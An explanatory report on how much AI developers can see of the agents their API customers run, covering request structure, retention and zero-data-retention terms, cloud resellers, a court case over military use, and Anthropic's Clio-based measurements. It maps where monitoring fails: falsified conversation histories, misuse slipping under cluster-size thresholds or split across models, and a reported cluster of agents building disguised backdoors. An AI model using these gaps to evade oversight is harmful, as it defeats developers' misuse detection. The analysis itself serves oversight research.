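# What AI developers can see of the agents their API customers run

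## How an agent runs on an API, and who sees which part

Companies that train large AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send messages to another over the internet. The customer writes software that sends text to the model and gets text back. Many customers now use this access to run agents. An agent is a model that has tools, such as a command line or a payment system, and runs in a loop to work towards a goal over many steps, sometimes for hours with nobody watching.

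The developer is the company that trains the model and sells access to it. The customer is the organisation that builds or runs the agent. The customer may buy access through a cloud platform, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell other companies' models from their own infrastructure. The end user, who gives the agent its task, is often someone else, such as an employee or client of the customer.

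Developers forbid certain uses of their models, such as breaking into computer systems, and want to know when an agent is doing something forbidden. But they usually can't watch the whole job. The model does its part one request at a time, on machines that the developer or a cloud platform runs, while most of what makes an agent an agent happens in the customer's software.

### Requests, tool calls and the loop

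In each request, the customer's software sends input to the model and receives a reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's basic interface, in which a request names a model, limits the length of the reply and contains a list of messages. Each message has a role, either "user" for input or "assistant" for the model's earlier replies. The customer can add standing instructions, called a system prompt, and descriptions of tools. The reply includes the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the input and output.

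A tool description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the form its inputs must take. When the model picks a tool, its reply contains a tool call, which is the tool's name with the inputs filled in. In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling*, the model is asked about the weather in Paris and replies with a call to a tool named get_weather with the input "Paris". The customer's software then looks up the weather and sends a second request containing the original question, the tool call and the temperature. After receiving this request, the model writes its answer.

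An agent repeats this exchange. The customer's software sends the task, the model replies with one or more tool calls, and the software runs them, adds the results to the conversation and sends a new request. This continues until the model gives a final answer, refuses or reaches a length limit. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own", and in the vast majority of tool traffic the customer's code runs the tools. This includes shell commands, file editing and browser control, for which Anthropic publishes the format of the tool call but the customer's machines carry it out. The exceptions are a few tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, chiefly web search, page fetching and code execution. With those, a single request can cover several rounds of work, and Anthropic handles both the tool call and its execution.

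A session is all the requests that belong to one agent's work on one task. The customer's software keeps the session's list of messages and decides what to send next. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes this as "one request, one model turn, and your application decides what happens next". A basic request doesn't need a label identifying its session or its position in that session.

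The role labels also don't reliably show where a person stepped in, because agent software sends reminders, skill instructions and scheduled prompts under the "user" role too. In the sessions used for *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests from records of real agent use, people wrote about 75% of the inputs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but only 31% in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A developer that treated every "user" message as a human instruction would badly overestimate how closely people supervise some agents.

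### A coding agent that takes 40 steps

Suppose a software firm sells a bug-fixing service that runs on a coding agent. The firm built the agent on one AI developer's model, but the agent can pass some jobs to a rival developer's model. A programmer at a client company reports that a nightly export of invoices keeps failing. The agent works on the problem for 40 steps. Each step is one request to a model and, for simplicity, at most one tool call.

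Steps 1 to 25 go to the first developer. The model requests a list of files, reads several, runs the export and reads the error. The firm's software carries out each command on the firm's machines, using a copy of the client's code. At step 25 the model calls a tool the firm named "delegate" and passes it a paragraph describing tests to write. The firm's software sends that paragraph to the second developer as the start of a new conversation, and the second developer's model works on the tests in steps 26 to 32. The software returns that model's final answer to the first model as the result of the "delegate" call. In steps 33 to 40 the first model repairs the export, runs the tests and writes a summary. The firm's software then installs the repair on the client's live system, under a rule that the firm wrote and did not send to either model.

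| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| First developer | 33 requests, with 32 tool calls and whatever results the firm sends back | The second model's seven requests, the firm's machines, the installation |
| Second developer | Seven requests that start from a paragraph about tests | The invoice fault and the 25 steps before the hand-off |
| Cloud platform, if the firm buys a model through one | The requests and replies for that model | The other model's share, and commands run elsewhere |
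| Customer (the firm) | All 40 steps, every command with its full output, the installation | The model's reasoning, where the developer encrypts it |
| End user (the programmer) | The fault report, any progress messages the firm displays, the repair | The requests and tool calls, and perhaps which models did the work |

The firm sees most, though not everything. By default, Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, save a log of each session with its messages, tool calls and results. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected these logs and found that the reasoning in them is encrypted. OpenAI's API also returns encrypted reasoning items by default, which the customer can store and send back with the next request but cannot read.

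The cloud platform's place in the table depends on the product. On Amazon Bedrock, and on the version of Claude that Google manages on its cloud, the cloud company is the data processor, meaning it handles data on the customer's behalf. For other cloud offerings, including another on Google's cloud and one on Amazon's, Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the processor. So two customers who run the same agent on the same model in the same company's cloud can have their text handled by different firms.

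A run of forty steps is not unusual. Zhu, Jacob and their co-authors collected about 4,300 sessions from the daily work of 43 people, containing roughly 350,000 model calls. The median session had 15 steps triggered by a tool result, the mean was 74, and a tenth of sessions had 135 or more. SyFI TraceLab, which covers a newer and larger pool of sessions from the same project, reports a median of 13 and a mean of 70. The sessions come from researchers recording their own coding, so the figures may not apply to customer service or trading agents.

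Splitting work between two developers is also realistic. Of the 43 people, 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, so 16 used both, and neither company could have reconstructed the work of those 16 from its own traffic. Handing over mid-task takes little extra programming. OpenAI's framework for building agents supports hand-offs and models from more than 100 providers, according to Tessl's *Memory and Sessions*, an entry in a software registry.

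### How much a late request gives away

The basic APIs keep no memory between requests. For step 20 to build on step 3, the customer's software has to send step 3 again, along with the rest of the conversation so far. Zhu and colleagues found that the median request contained about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation and 875 new tokens.

Suppose the opening request in the invoice job has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,700, which is close to the average growth in the Claude sessions that the researchers measured. The nth request to the first developer then contains 10,000 + 1,700 × (n − 1) tokens, so the 33rd contains about 64,000. All 33 together come to about 1.2 million, which means the developer receives the same material about 19 times on average. The last request alone contains nearly everything that the first model was given and wrote in reply. A classifier, an automated system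 that scores content for signs of misuse, can therefore judge a late step in light of the early ones without any stored record, provided it reads the whole request.

The history that the developer receives can be incomplete or false. When a long session nears the model's limit, compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 18% of Codex sessions and under 5% of Claude Code sessions, and the invoice job would probably be too short for it. The history also leaves out the second model's seven steps and includes only the result that the firm's software passed on. The customer supplies this history and can alter it. Anthropic allows "assistant" messages that its model never produced, and a tool result is whatever text the customer's software puts there. An honest customer has no reason to falsify either, but a customer who wants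 to mislead the model, or anyone monitoring it, can do so.

Newer interfaces keep the conversation on the developer's side, so each request needs only the new material and a reference to what came before. OpenAI's Responses API saves each response for 30 days unless the customer switches storage off. Google's Interactions API, which Google recommends for all new projects, stores the history by default, for 55 days on the paid tier. Anthropic has a similar trial feature that holds a conversation in memory for at most an hour after its last use. A saved chain of references gives the developer a ready-made link between an agent's steps, which basic requests lack. Agents can also send short requests without saved history. OpenAI's WebSocket mode lets an agent send only its new input over an open connection even under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer does not store prompts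 and outputs after replying, with some exceptions.

Without storage, a developer can still see much of a session while it runs, but it cannot connect the work done in different sessions or accounts. The firm's next job starts a fresh conversation that contains nothing about invoices. The API key on each request identifies the account, but without Monday's text the developer cannot compare Monday's job with Thursday's, or notice that two accounts are working on the same target.

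### What a developer can hold, and what it misses

Records of API traffic consist of content and metadata. Content is the text itself: prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results. Metadata describes the traffic, such as the account, the time, the model and the number of tokens. For the public version of the *TraceLab* data, Zhu and colleagues removed the users' messages and the text of tool inputs and outputs, but kept character counts, token counts, timestamps and pseudonyms. Anyone can work out from what remains how long a session ran and roughly what it cost, but not whether the agent was repairing an invoice system or breaking into one.

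Classifier results fall between content and metadata. OpenAI counts them as metadata derived from content, and may keep them with prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs, which are temporary records used to find misuse. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers whose prompts and outputs it does not store. A series of results can be informative. Microsoft, for example, scores accounts on its own cloud by how often and how severely its classifiers flag them, and treats repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards as a sign of intent. But a result is only as good as the classifier that produced it, and once the text is gone, nobody can check the result or run a better classifier on the same session.

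Three separate limits follow, and loosening one does little to loosen the others. The first is that the developer may not keep the content. In the invoice job, it would then have only 33 timestamps, some token counts and perhaps 33 classifier scores, and could not answer a question about the job a week later.

A developer may also be unable to link requests to one another, even when it has their content. Anthropic acknowledged in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) that it had no reliable way to group its API requests into sessions. Each request in a session repeats the one before, and developers' serving systems take advantage of this by briefly keeping the processed form of a conversation in memory so that the model need not process it again. In the *TraceLab* data, about 96% of input tokens came from such a cache. But a shared opening is weak evidence of a shared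 session, because every job the firm runs may begin with the same system prompt and tool list. Compaction and hand-offs to another model also interrupt the repetition. Anthropic deletes the cached material and its identifying hashes promptly after the cache expires. In the example, only the firm knows that the requests it sends to the two developers belong together.

Finally, the developer never sees some actions. It receives the instruction to run a command and, later, text presented as the output. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered were executed, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. The installation on the client's live system, arguably the riskiest moment of the invoice job, does not appear in either developer's traffic, so keeping prompts for longer would not reveal it.

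A developer can follow an agent's work more easily when it runs the agent itself. Anthropic can link requests in Claude Code and follow a piece of work from start to finish because it built the loop. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell hosted agents, where the customer supplies a task and tools and the developer's software does the rest. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes an event history that stays on Anthropic's servers and that the customer can fetch in full. OpenAI's equivalent, the Agents API, retains the state of each session. Such a log shows the developer from the outset how the steps are linked. If the customer chooses to run the commands on its own machines, the log records what those machines send back.

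## What contracts and product documents let developers keep

A developer holds the text of every request for at least as long as the model takes to reply. What the developer may keep after that depends on the customer's contract, on the features the agent uses and, if the customer buys through a cloud platform, on the cloud company's terms.

Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic makes a similar promise about the data it retains. Neither promise rules out storage, and by default OpenAI keeps a copy of customers' text to check for misuse.

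### Thirty days by default

By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API and keeps them for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or someone else from harm. It also stores what it calls application state, the data a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file. Much of this data is kept until the customer deletes it.

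Anthropic's default is less clear, because two of its pages give different rules. In the June 2026 version of *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic committed to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy, and features or agreements that set another period. It had given the same 30-day period in November 2025. But in its developer documentation from November and December 2026, it says that prompts and outputs are "not retained by default". The only exception it gives there is for Covered Models, its most capable ones, for which it requires 30-day retention.

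The second statement ("not retained") most likely describes what individual features store in order to work, and ordinary API text most likely still sits on Anthropic's systems for up to 30 days. Taken literally, the statement would give every customer something close to ZDR on all but the most capable models. But elsewhere in the same documentation, Anthropic labels the 30-day console setting "Standard data retention", sends readers to the first page for its standard policy, and tells customers who want ZDR to ask its sales team. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it also told customers without ZDR that the Covered Models rule would change nothing for them, which makes sense only if it was already storing their text. Anthropic may instead have changed its default after June without updating everything else. Only a customer's own contract would show which explanation is right.

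| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API text | Kept in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Deleted within 30 days, on the likelier reading |
| Who can have ZDR | Customers that OpenAI approves, for a whole organisation or a single project | Customers that Anthropic approves, one organisation at a time |
| Text that a classifier flags under ZDR | Not kept, unless OpenAI has withdrawn ZDR from that customer for that model | May be kept for up to two years |
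| Classifier results under ZDR | Apparently kept, as metadata | Kept |
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Kept for manual review | No separate rule, but the exception for flagged content applies |
| Legal duty to keep data | Overrides the 30-day limit | Overrides both the default and ZDR |

The rules on who may read stored text are less complete. Anthropic says that, by default, its staff cannot read conversations retained for Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter. OpenAI offers to exclude text from human review under certain special arrangements, which implies that its staff can read the ordinary logs.

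### Who gets zero data retention

Customers who get OpenAI's prior approval and accept further conditions can choose between two arrangements. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's prompts and responses out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs but still lets the customer use features that store data. Under this arrangement, OpenAI might store a conversation for 30 days so that the invoice firm's agent could continue it, but the abuse-monitoring logs would contain none of its text. ZDR also keeps prompts and responses out of those logs, and it turns off storage in OpenAI's two main text-generation interfaces, even if the customer's software requests it.

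With either arrangement, the customer becomes responsible for making its users follow OpenAI's policies. The customer sees most of the agent's work, so this can work well when an honest firm has a dishonest user, but it doesn't help when the firm itself breaks the policies.

Anthropic also approves ZDR case by case, and a company with several organisations on its platform needs separate approval for each. A customer with ZDR can turn 30-day retention back on for a single workspace, and at OpenAI the choice can differ by project. The developer may therefore store text from only some of a company's agents.

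None of these documents gives the number of customers with ZDR or the share of traffic it covers, so nobody outside the companies can work out how much agent activity is missing from the developers' records. OpenAI requires customers who want their data stored in any region outside the United States to get approval for abuse-monitoring controls first. A European bank that only wanted its data kept in Europe would therefore have to apply for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, both of which limit what OpenAI logs. This suggests that the two arrangements reach well beyond customers with unusual secrets, though it doesn't show how far.

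### What survives zero data retention

The name suggests that nothing remains, but both companies make exceptions, and the exceptions differ.

Anthropic's main exception is for chats and sessions that its automated trust and safety systems flag. It may keep their inputs and outputs for up to two years, whatever arrangement the customer has. Under its standard commercial terms, it can keep the classifier scores from flagged chats for up to seven years. It also keeps classifier results for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), but the terms for those customers do not specify how long.

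OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes ZDR more strictly. It states that OpenAI does not retain prompts or responses after processing and that its staff cannot review them, with an exception for images. OpenAI scans image and file inputs when they arrive, and if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, it keeps the image for manual review. The company explains that the law requires it to report such material. When ordinary text is flagged, OpenAI appears to keep only the classifier result, because it excludes "customer content" from its logs and counts classifier results as metadata.

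OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a specific customer for particular models, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It has to tell the customer in writing beforehand. This is called Safety Retention, and it lets OpenAI keep and read the content that its classifiers flag on those models. The customer's other traffic is handled as before. The advance notice is fair to an honest customer whose user is misusing the models, but a customer involved in the misuse would also learn that OpenAI was about to start keeping evidence.

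Most of these exceptions depend on a classifier flagging a request while the developer is processing it. A late request repeats most of the conversation in its session, so flagging that one request can be enough to keep most of the session. If the invoice firm had ZDR and a classifier at Anthropic flagged only the 33rd request, Anthropic could keep that request, which would contain most of what the first model read and wrote. It would have no text from the firm's earlier jobs unless a classifier had flagged those too. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction individually.

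Courts can override a promise to delete. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve logs that it would normally have deleted. According to Proqtor's blog, which summarises OpenAI's account, the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to standard API traffic, but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with ZDR. While the order was in force, OpenAI had to keep standard customers' text beyond the usual 30 days, but it had no stored text from ZDR customers to preserve. This helps to explain why a company with sensitive data might insist on ZDR even if it fully trusts the developer.

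### Which agent features fall outside it

Even for an approved customer, whether ZDR applies depends on the feature. The rules below for the features that agents use most are from Anthropic's documentation as of early December 2026.

| What the agent uses | Where the work happens | Under Anthropic's ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic message requests | Model on Anthropic's servers, loop on the customer's | Eligible |
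| Bash, text editor, browser use, computer use, memory | Customer's machines | Eligible |
| Web search and page fetching | Anthropic's servers | Eligible, but not the newer versions at their default settings |
| Code execution | Containers that Anthropic runs | Not eligible, data kept for up to 30 days |
| MCP connector | Anthropic's servers, which contact outside tools | Not eligible, standard retention |
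| Batch processing | Anthropic's servers | Not eligible, kept for 29 days |
| Files API | Anthropic's servers | Not eligible, kept until deletion or a set expiry |
| Managed Agents | Anthropic's servers run the loop | Not eligible, transcripts kept until the customer deletes them |

Bash lets a model run commands on a command line, and computer use lets it operate a screen, mouse and keyboard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The MCP connector makes that connection from Anthropic's side. If the customer's software contacts the tool itself, Anthropic sees an ordinary tool call, which zero data retention (ZDR) can cover.

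A feature's eligibility depends on how it works and has little to do with how much harm it could do. In November, Anthropic described the ineligible features as typically "stateful", meaning that they have to store jobs, files or the contents of a container to work. Anthropic needs to store a batch of documents to be summarised, but not a bash command, even though the command can do far more damage.

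OpenAI makes a similar distinction. The interfaces that customers use to run their own agent loops are eligible for zero data retention (ZDR), but its Agents API, saved conversations, files and batches are not. Unlike Anthropic, which excludes code execution from ZDR, OpenAI allows its hosted command line within a ZDR-eligible interface. The container may hold temporary files while it is active, and OpenAI deletes them when the container expires.

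A customer can lose ZDR coverage without noticing. When an organisation with ZDR uses an ineligible feature, Anthropic's API generally accepts the request and stores the data under that feature's own policy. Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its terms that instructions to use such features "may override the zero data retention controls". For customers who have set up its service for health data under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the API instead rejects most requests that include an ineligible feature. The newer versions of web search and page fetching make it easier to lose ZDR coverage by accident, because by default they filter results by running code, and code execution is not eligible. The customer has to change a setting to stay covered.

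Suppose the invoice firm used only Anthropic's models. If it ran the agent as a hosted Managed Agent, Anthropic would keep a full transcript, organised as one session, until the firm deleted it. If the firm built its own loop on standard terms, Anthropic would have up to 30 days of separate requests with no label connecting them. If it built its own loop and had ZDR, Anthropic would normally have classifier results and some metadata, and the commands would run on machines Anthropic cannot see. A developer can therefore know least about the agents that customers build and run themselves, even when they do the same work as hosted ones.

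This makes it harder to learn about risky agents from the developer's records, because a customer who wants privacy, for good or bad reasons, has a clear incentive to build its own. The approval process counters this, because a criminal who opens an account with a stolen card is unlikely to pass a sales team's review and so would probably be on standard terms. Hidden misuse under ZDR seems more likely to come from an approved company's employee or client, or from someone who has stolen its API key.

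In early November 2026, Anthropic excluded every part of Managed Agents, its hosted agent product, from zero data retention (ZDR), even when the agent's commands ran in the customer's own sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). By 4 December, it had made an exception for self-hosted Managed Agents, where the customer stores the transcripts. An agent can now run on Anthropic's own product without leaving a transcript with Anthropic, so this is no longer a clear difference between hosted agents and those that customers build. By the same date, Anthropic had also renamed its existing arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and added Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which safety records go to the customer's own storage.

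### When the cloud company holds the data

The terms above apply when the developer is the data processor. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company is the processor, and Anthropic refers customers to that company's documents for the equivalent controls. Bedrock customers therefore have to ask Amazon how long anyone keeps their prompts and who may read them.

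Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Covered Models on every platform, but on Bedrock and on Google's agent platform the stored text stays in the cloud company's environment, so retention there doesn't mean that Anthropic has the text. Anthropic says it needs retention because it can detect some attacks only by running its classifiers across many requests. It doesn't explain on its retention page who runs this analysis when Amazon or Google holds the text, or what Anthropic learns from it.

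In Microsoft Foundry, the customer sets retention separately for each Azure subscription, so a company with ZDR on one subscription has to create another to use a Covered Model. Microsoft's role also differs from Amazon's on Bedrock, because Microsoft sells access to Claude but Anthropic is the data processor.

When Google sells its own models, it is both the developer and the cloud platform, so there is no question of which company has the text. Its Interactions API keeps a 55-day history so that an agent can continue a conversation, which makes that history more like OpenAI's application state than an abuse-monitoring log.

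These arrangements make it harder to track a customer who uses several routes to the same model. If a group ran half of its agents through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's API, each company would process only half of the text, and the group's account with each might look small and unremarkable.

### Models on classified government networks

A legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has made public unusually precise facts about customers that a developer cannot monitor at all. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The company had refused to drop two restrictions from its contracts with the military, one on the mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. It sued in California and challenged a parallel designation in a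 federal appeals court in Washington.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see these scores or the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

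The order describes the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. When a commercial customer has ZDR, Anthropic's classifiers can still examine each request and flag it. In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic cannot see any flags or risk scores, though someone with access to the partner platform might be able to read the scores.

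Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that it had little control, because the Pentagon's case against it rested partly on the fear that it could interfere. An internal Pentagon memorandum had warned that the company might disable a model or change how it behaved during military operations. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in April the company told the appeals court it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch". The government had strong reason to contest this, but in the California case it ended up not doing so. The judge, who ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful, noted that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. The court record is therefore better evidence than a company's description of its own product, although it covers only one developer and one customer.

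On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the parallel designation, which rested on a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing certain tasks. A developer could make such changes before handing over a model, so this fear doesn't depend on Anthropic being able to watch the model in use. If the Pentagon or a contractor broke either of the two restrictions, Anthropic would have to learn of it from someone else.

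## What developers have measured in API traffic

Anthropic processes every request its ordinary API customers send, so it can see far more of their work than of the Pentagon's. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic sampled that traffic from late 2025 and early 2026 to estimate what customers' agents do, how risky the work is and how closely people supervise it. The sample came from its own public API, so it presumably left out agents that use Claude through Amazon or Google.

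### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic studied individual tool calls because it couldn't group requests into sessions. It sampled 998,481 calls at random and had Claude read each one along with the system prompt and the conversation up to that point. Claude estimated how complex the goal was, whether a person was involved, whether the agent had safeguards such as restricted permissions, and whether the action could be undone.

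Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it was operating independently. Anthropic set no strict criteria for each score so that Claude could consider factors nobody had anticipated. The scores are therefore better for comparing two actions than for judging how risky either one is.

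| What Claude judged | Share of tool calls | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| The work is software engineering | Nearly 50% | Long coding jobs count many times |
| The agent has at least one safeguard | 80% | An upper bound, if read as direct human oversight |
| A person is involved in some way | 73% | An upper bound |
| A person is involved, on the simplest tasks | 87% | An upper bound |
| A person is involved, on highly complex tasks | 67% | An upper bound |
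| The action is irreversible | 0.8% | Some of the actions may be tests |

The figures for human involvement are upper bounds because Claude's mistakes were mostly overcounts. When Anthropic checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was moderating a message that a user had written. So at least a quarter of the calls probably came from agents that nobody was steering at the time. A person may still have reviewed some of that work afterwards, which the requests wouldn't show.

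People were less involved in harder work, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may assign harder tasks. It couldn't test the second explanation because it cannot measure how experienced API users are.

Sampling by tool call over-represents agents that take many steps. The invoice job would have 32 chances of entering the first developer's sample, while an agent that made one payment would have only one. Software engineering may therefore account for a smaller share of agents than of tool calls.

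The 0.8% figure is also easy to misread, because it is a share of calls rather than jobs. It represents about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample, such as sending emails to customers. If every job had 32 calls and the irreversible ones fell at random, about 23% of jobs would include at least one. The true share is probably lower, because some kinds of agent almost certainly take far more of these actions than others. Anthropic would need whole sessions to find out, and even whole sessions would leave out steps like the installation at the end of the invoice job.

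After scoring the calls, Anthropic grouped similar ones into clusters and averaged the scores in each cluster. Most of the actions were low-risk. The riskiest cluster it listed, at 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, involved building backdoors disguised as ordinary development features to steal API keys. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, and agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy.

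Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, but it couldn't confirm this or tell whether the trades went through. Evaluations are hard to distinguish from thefts because realistic tests are designed to look like thefts, and a thief can claim to be running a test. The study is therefore poor evidence of how much harm agents did.

### How Clio summarises conversations that staff don't read

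The study relied on Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis tool, which the company called Clio until it renamed it Anthropic Insights in 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process that works roughly as follows:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private details. For the invoice job, it might write "fix a scheduled export that keeps failing".
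2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into clusters.
3. Software discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, such as "Debug failing scheduled jobs".
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
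6. A model arranges the clusters into broader categories, which staff can browse.

Staff see titles, descriptions and totals, but not the conversations. In 2024, running the method on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could easily afford to use it on large samples.

Tamkin and colleagues tested how well Clio identifies topics by generating 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of the chats to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on artificial chats about harmful topics. The researchers think this was partly because the model was evasive about such material.

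Judgements about behaviour are harder to trust. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that its published accuracy figures don't apply to questions about how a model behaved or how a user felt. It adds that cluster names tend to exaggerate harm, because the naming instructions favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour and Claude tends to find a problem when asked to look for one. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

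The company therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and to use cluster descriptions only to see roughly what each category contains. By that standard, the API study's percentages are more reliable than its cluster titles. The percentages come from classifications of individual calls, and Claude could answer "not inferable" when it couldn't tell. The title about disguised backdoors may make the typical call in that cluster sound worse than it was.

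Clio is much better at finding what thousands of customers do than at finding one customer doing something terrible. If Anthropic samples one tool call in a thousand and a criminal's agent makes 5,000 calls, about five will enter the sample, all from one account. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. Under a rule like that, Anthropic would drop the criminal's five calls or merge them into a larger cluster, even if the criminal made no effort to hide.

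Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can miss misuse when a user disguises the purpose of a request or splits the work across requests to different models. They also say it is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

In 2026, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from clusters it planned to publish. They couldn't, but they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. This is sensible for published research, but future studies will show even less about unusual agents.

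For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and can link the results to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together and removed them. Anthropic also runs these searches on part of its API traffic, though the 2024 paper includes no results from that traffic. Even without the two privacy limits, Clio depends on repetition, so it is more likely to find a network of accounts than one careful person.

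Anthropic did not mention zero data retention (ZDR) in its post on the API study. In the 2024 paper, it excluded ZDR customers from its research on chats and certain accounts, including trusted organisations with ZDR, from its safety investigations. If it did the same in 2026, the API percentages leave out some of the customers with the most sensitive data, and the study's low average risk may not apply to them.

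### What whole sessions add

Anthropic could answer more questions about Claude Code, where it has data on whole sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns got longer between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45.

The sessions also help to explain why people seem less involved in complex work. New users let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. From a single tool call on the API, a developer may be able to tell that nobody approved it, but not whether someone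 was watching and ready to stop the agent.

Claude Code's users mostly write software, which is easier to check than legal or medical work, so the same pattern may not hold for other agents. By default, users must also approve each action, which may explain some of the difference between new and experienced users.

Without sessions, one job can look like several. According to a later Anthropic report on the economic uses of Claude, quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, Claude Code "splits coding work into smaller API calls, which are labeled as distinct tasks". A repair like the invoice job could then appear in the statistics as several kinds of work.

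OpenAI has a similar advantage with its own coding agent, Codex. For *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to study how Codex was used on personal plans, on business plans and by OpenAI's staff. In a small sample of personal accounts, the share of users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Anthropic drew its API sample before most of that rise, so its figures on autonomy and supervision may already be out of date.

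Johnston and colleagues also found that about a third of users on business plans ran two or more agents at once at some point during a week in June 2026. Nearly 29% of OpenAI's staff ran at least five. So a developer that could link requests into sessions would still have to work out which sessions belonged to the same project. The study focuses on work and productivity and doesn't cover agents that API customers build, so it adds to Anthropic's study but isn't a check on its results.

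*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), a study of computer memory use in live AI services, reports that in one research application, the software issued more than 89% of the model calls the researchers classified without a new message from the user. They could measure this directly because the application recorded a turn counter, which basic API requests lack.

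### What outsiders can count

Anthropic's 2026 pilot, which let three outside groups use its analysis tool, included no API data, so outside researchers have had to find other data. One option is to study the tools that agents use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and tracked downloads for 42,498 of them.

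The share of downloads that went to tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes work, but Stein found fast growth in tools for financial transactions, where a mistake can cost money immediately. The study covers every developer's models, which no single developer's traffic does. But Stein could not see whether anyone used a tool after downloading it, and the data leave out private tools that companies build.

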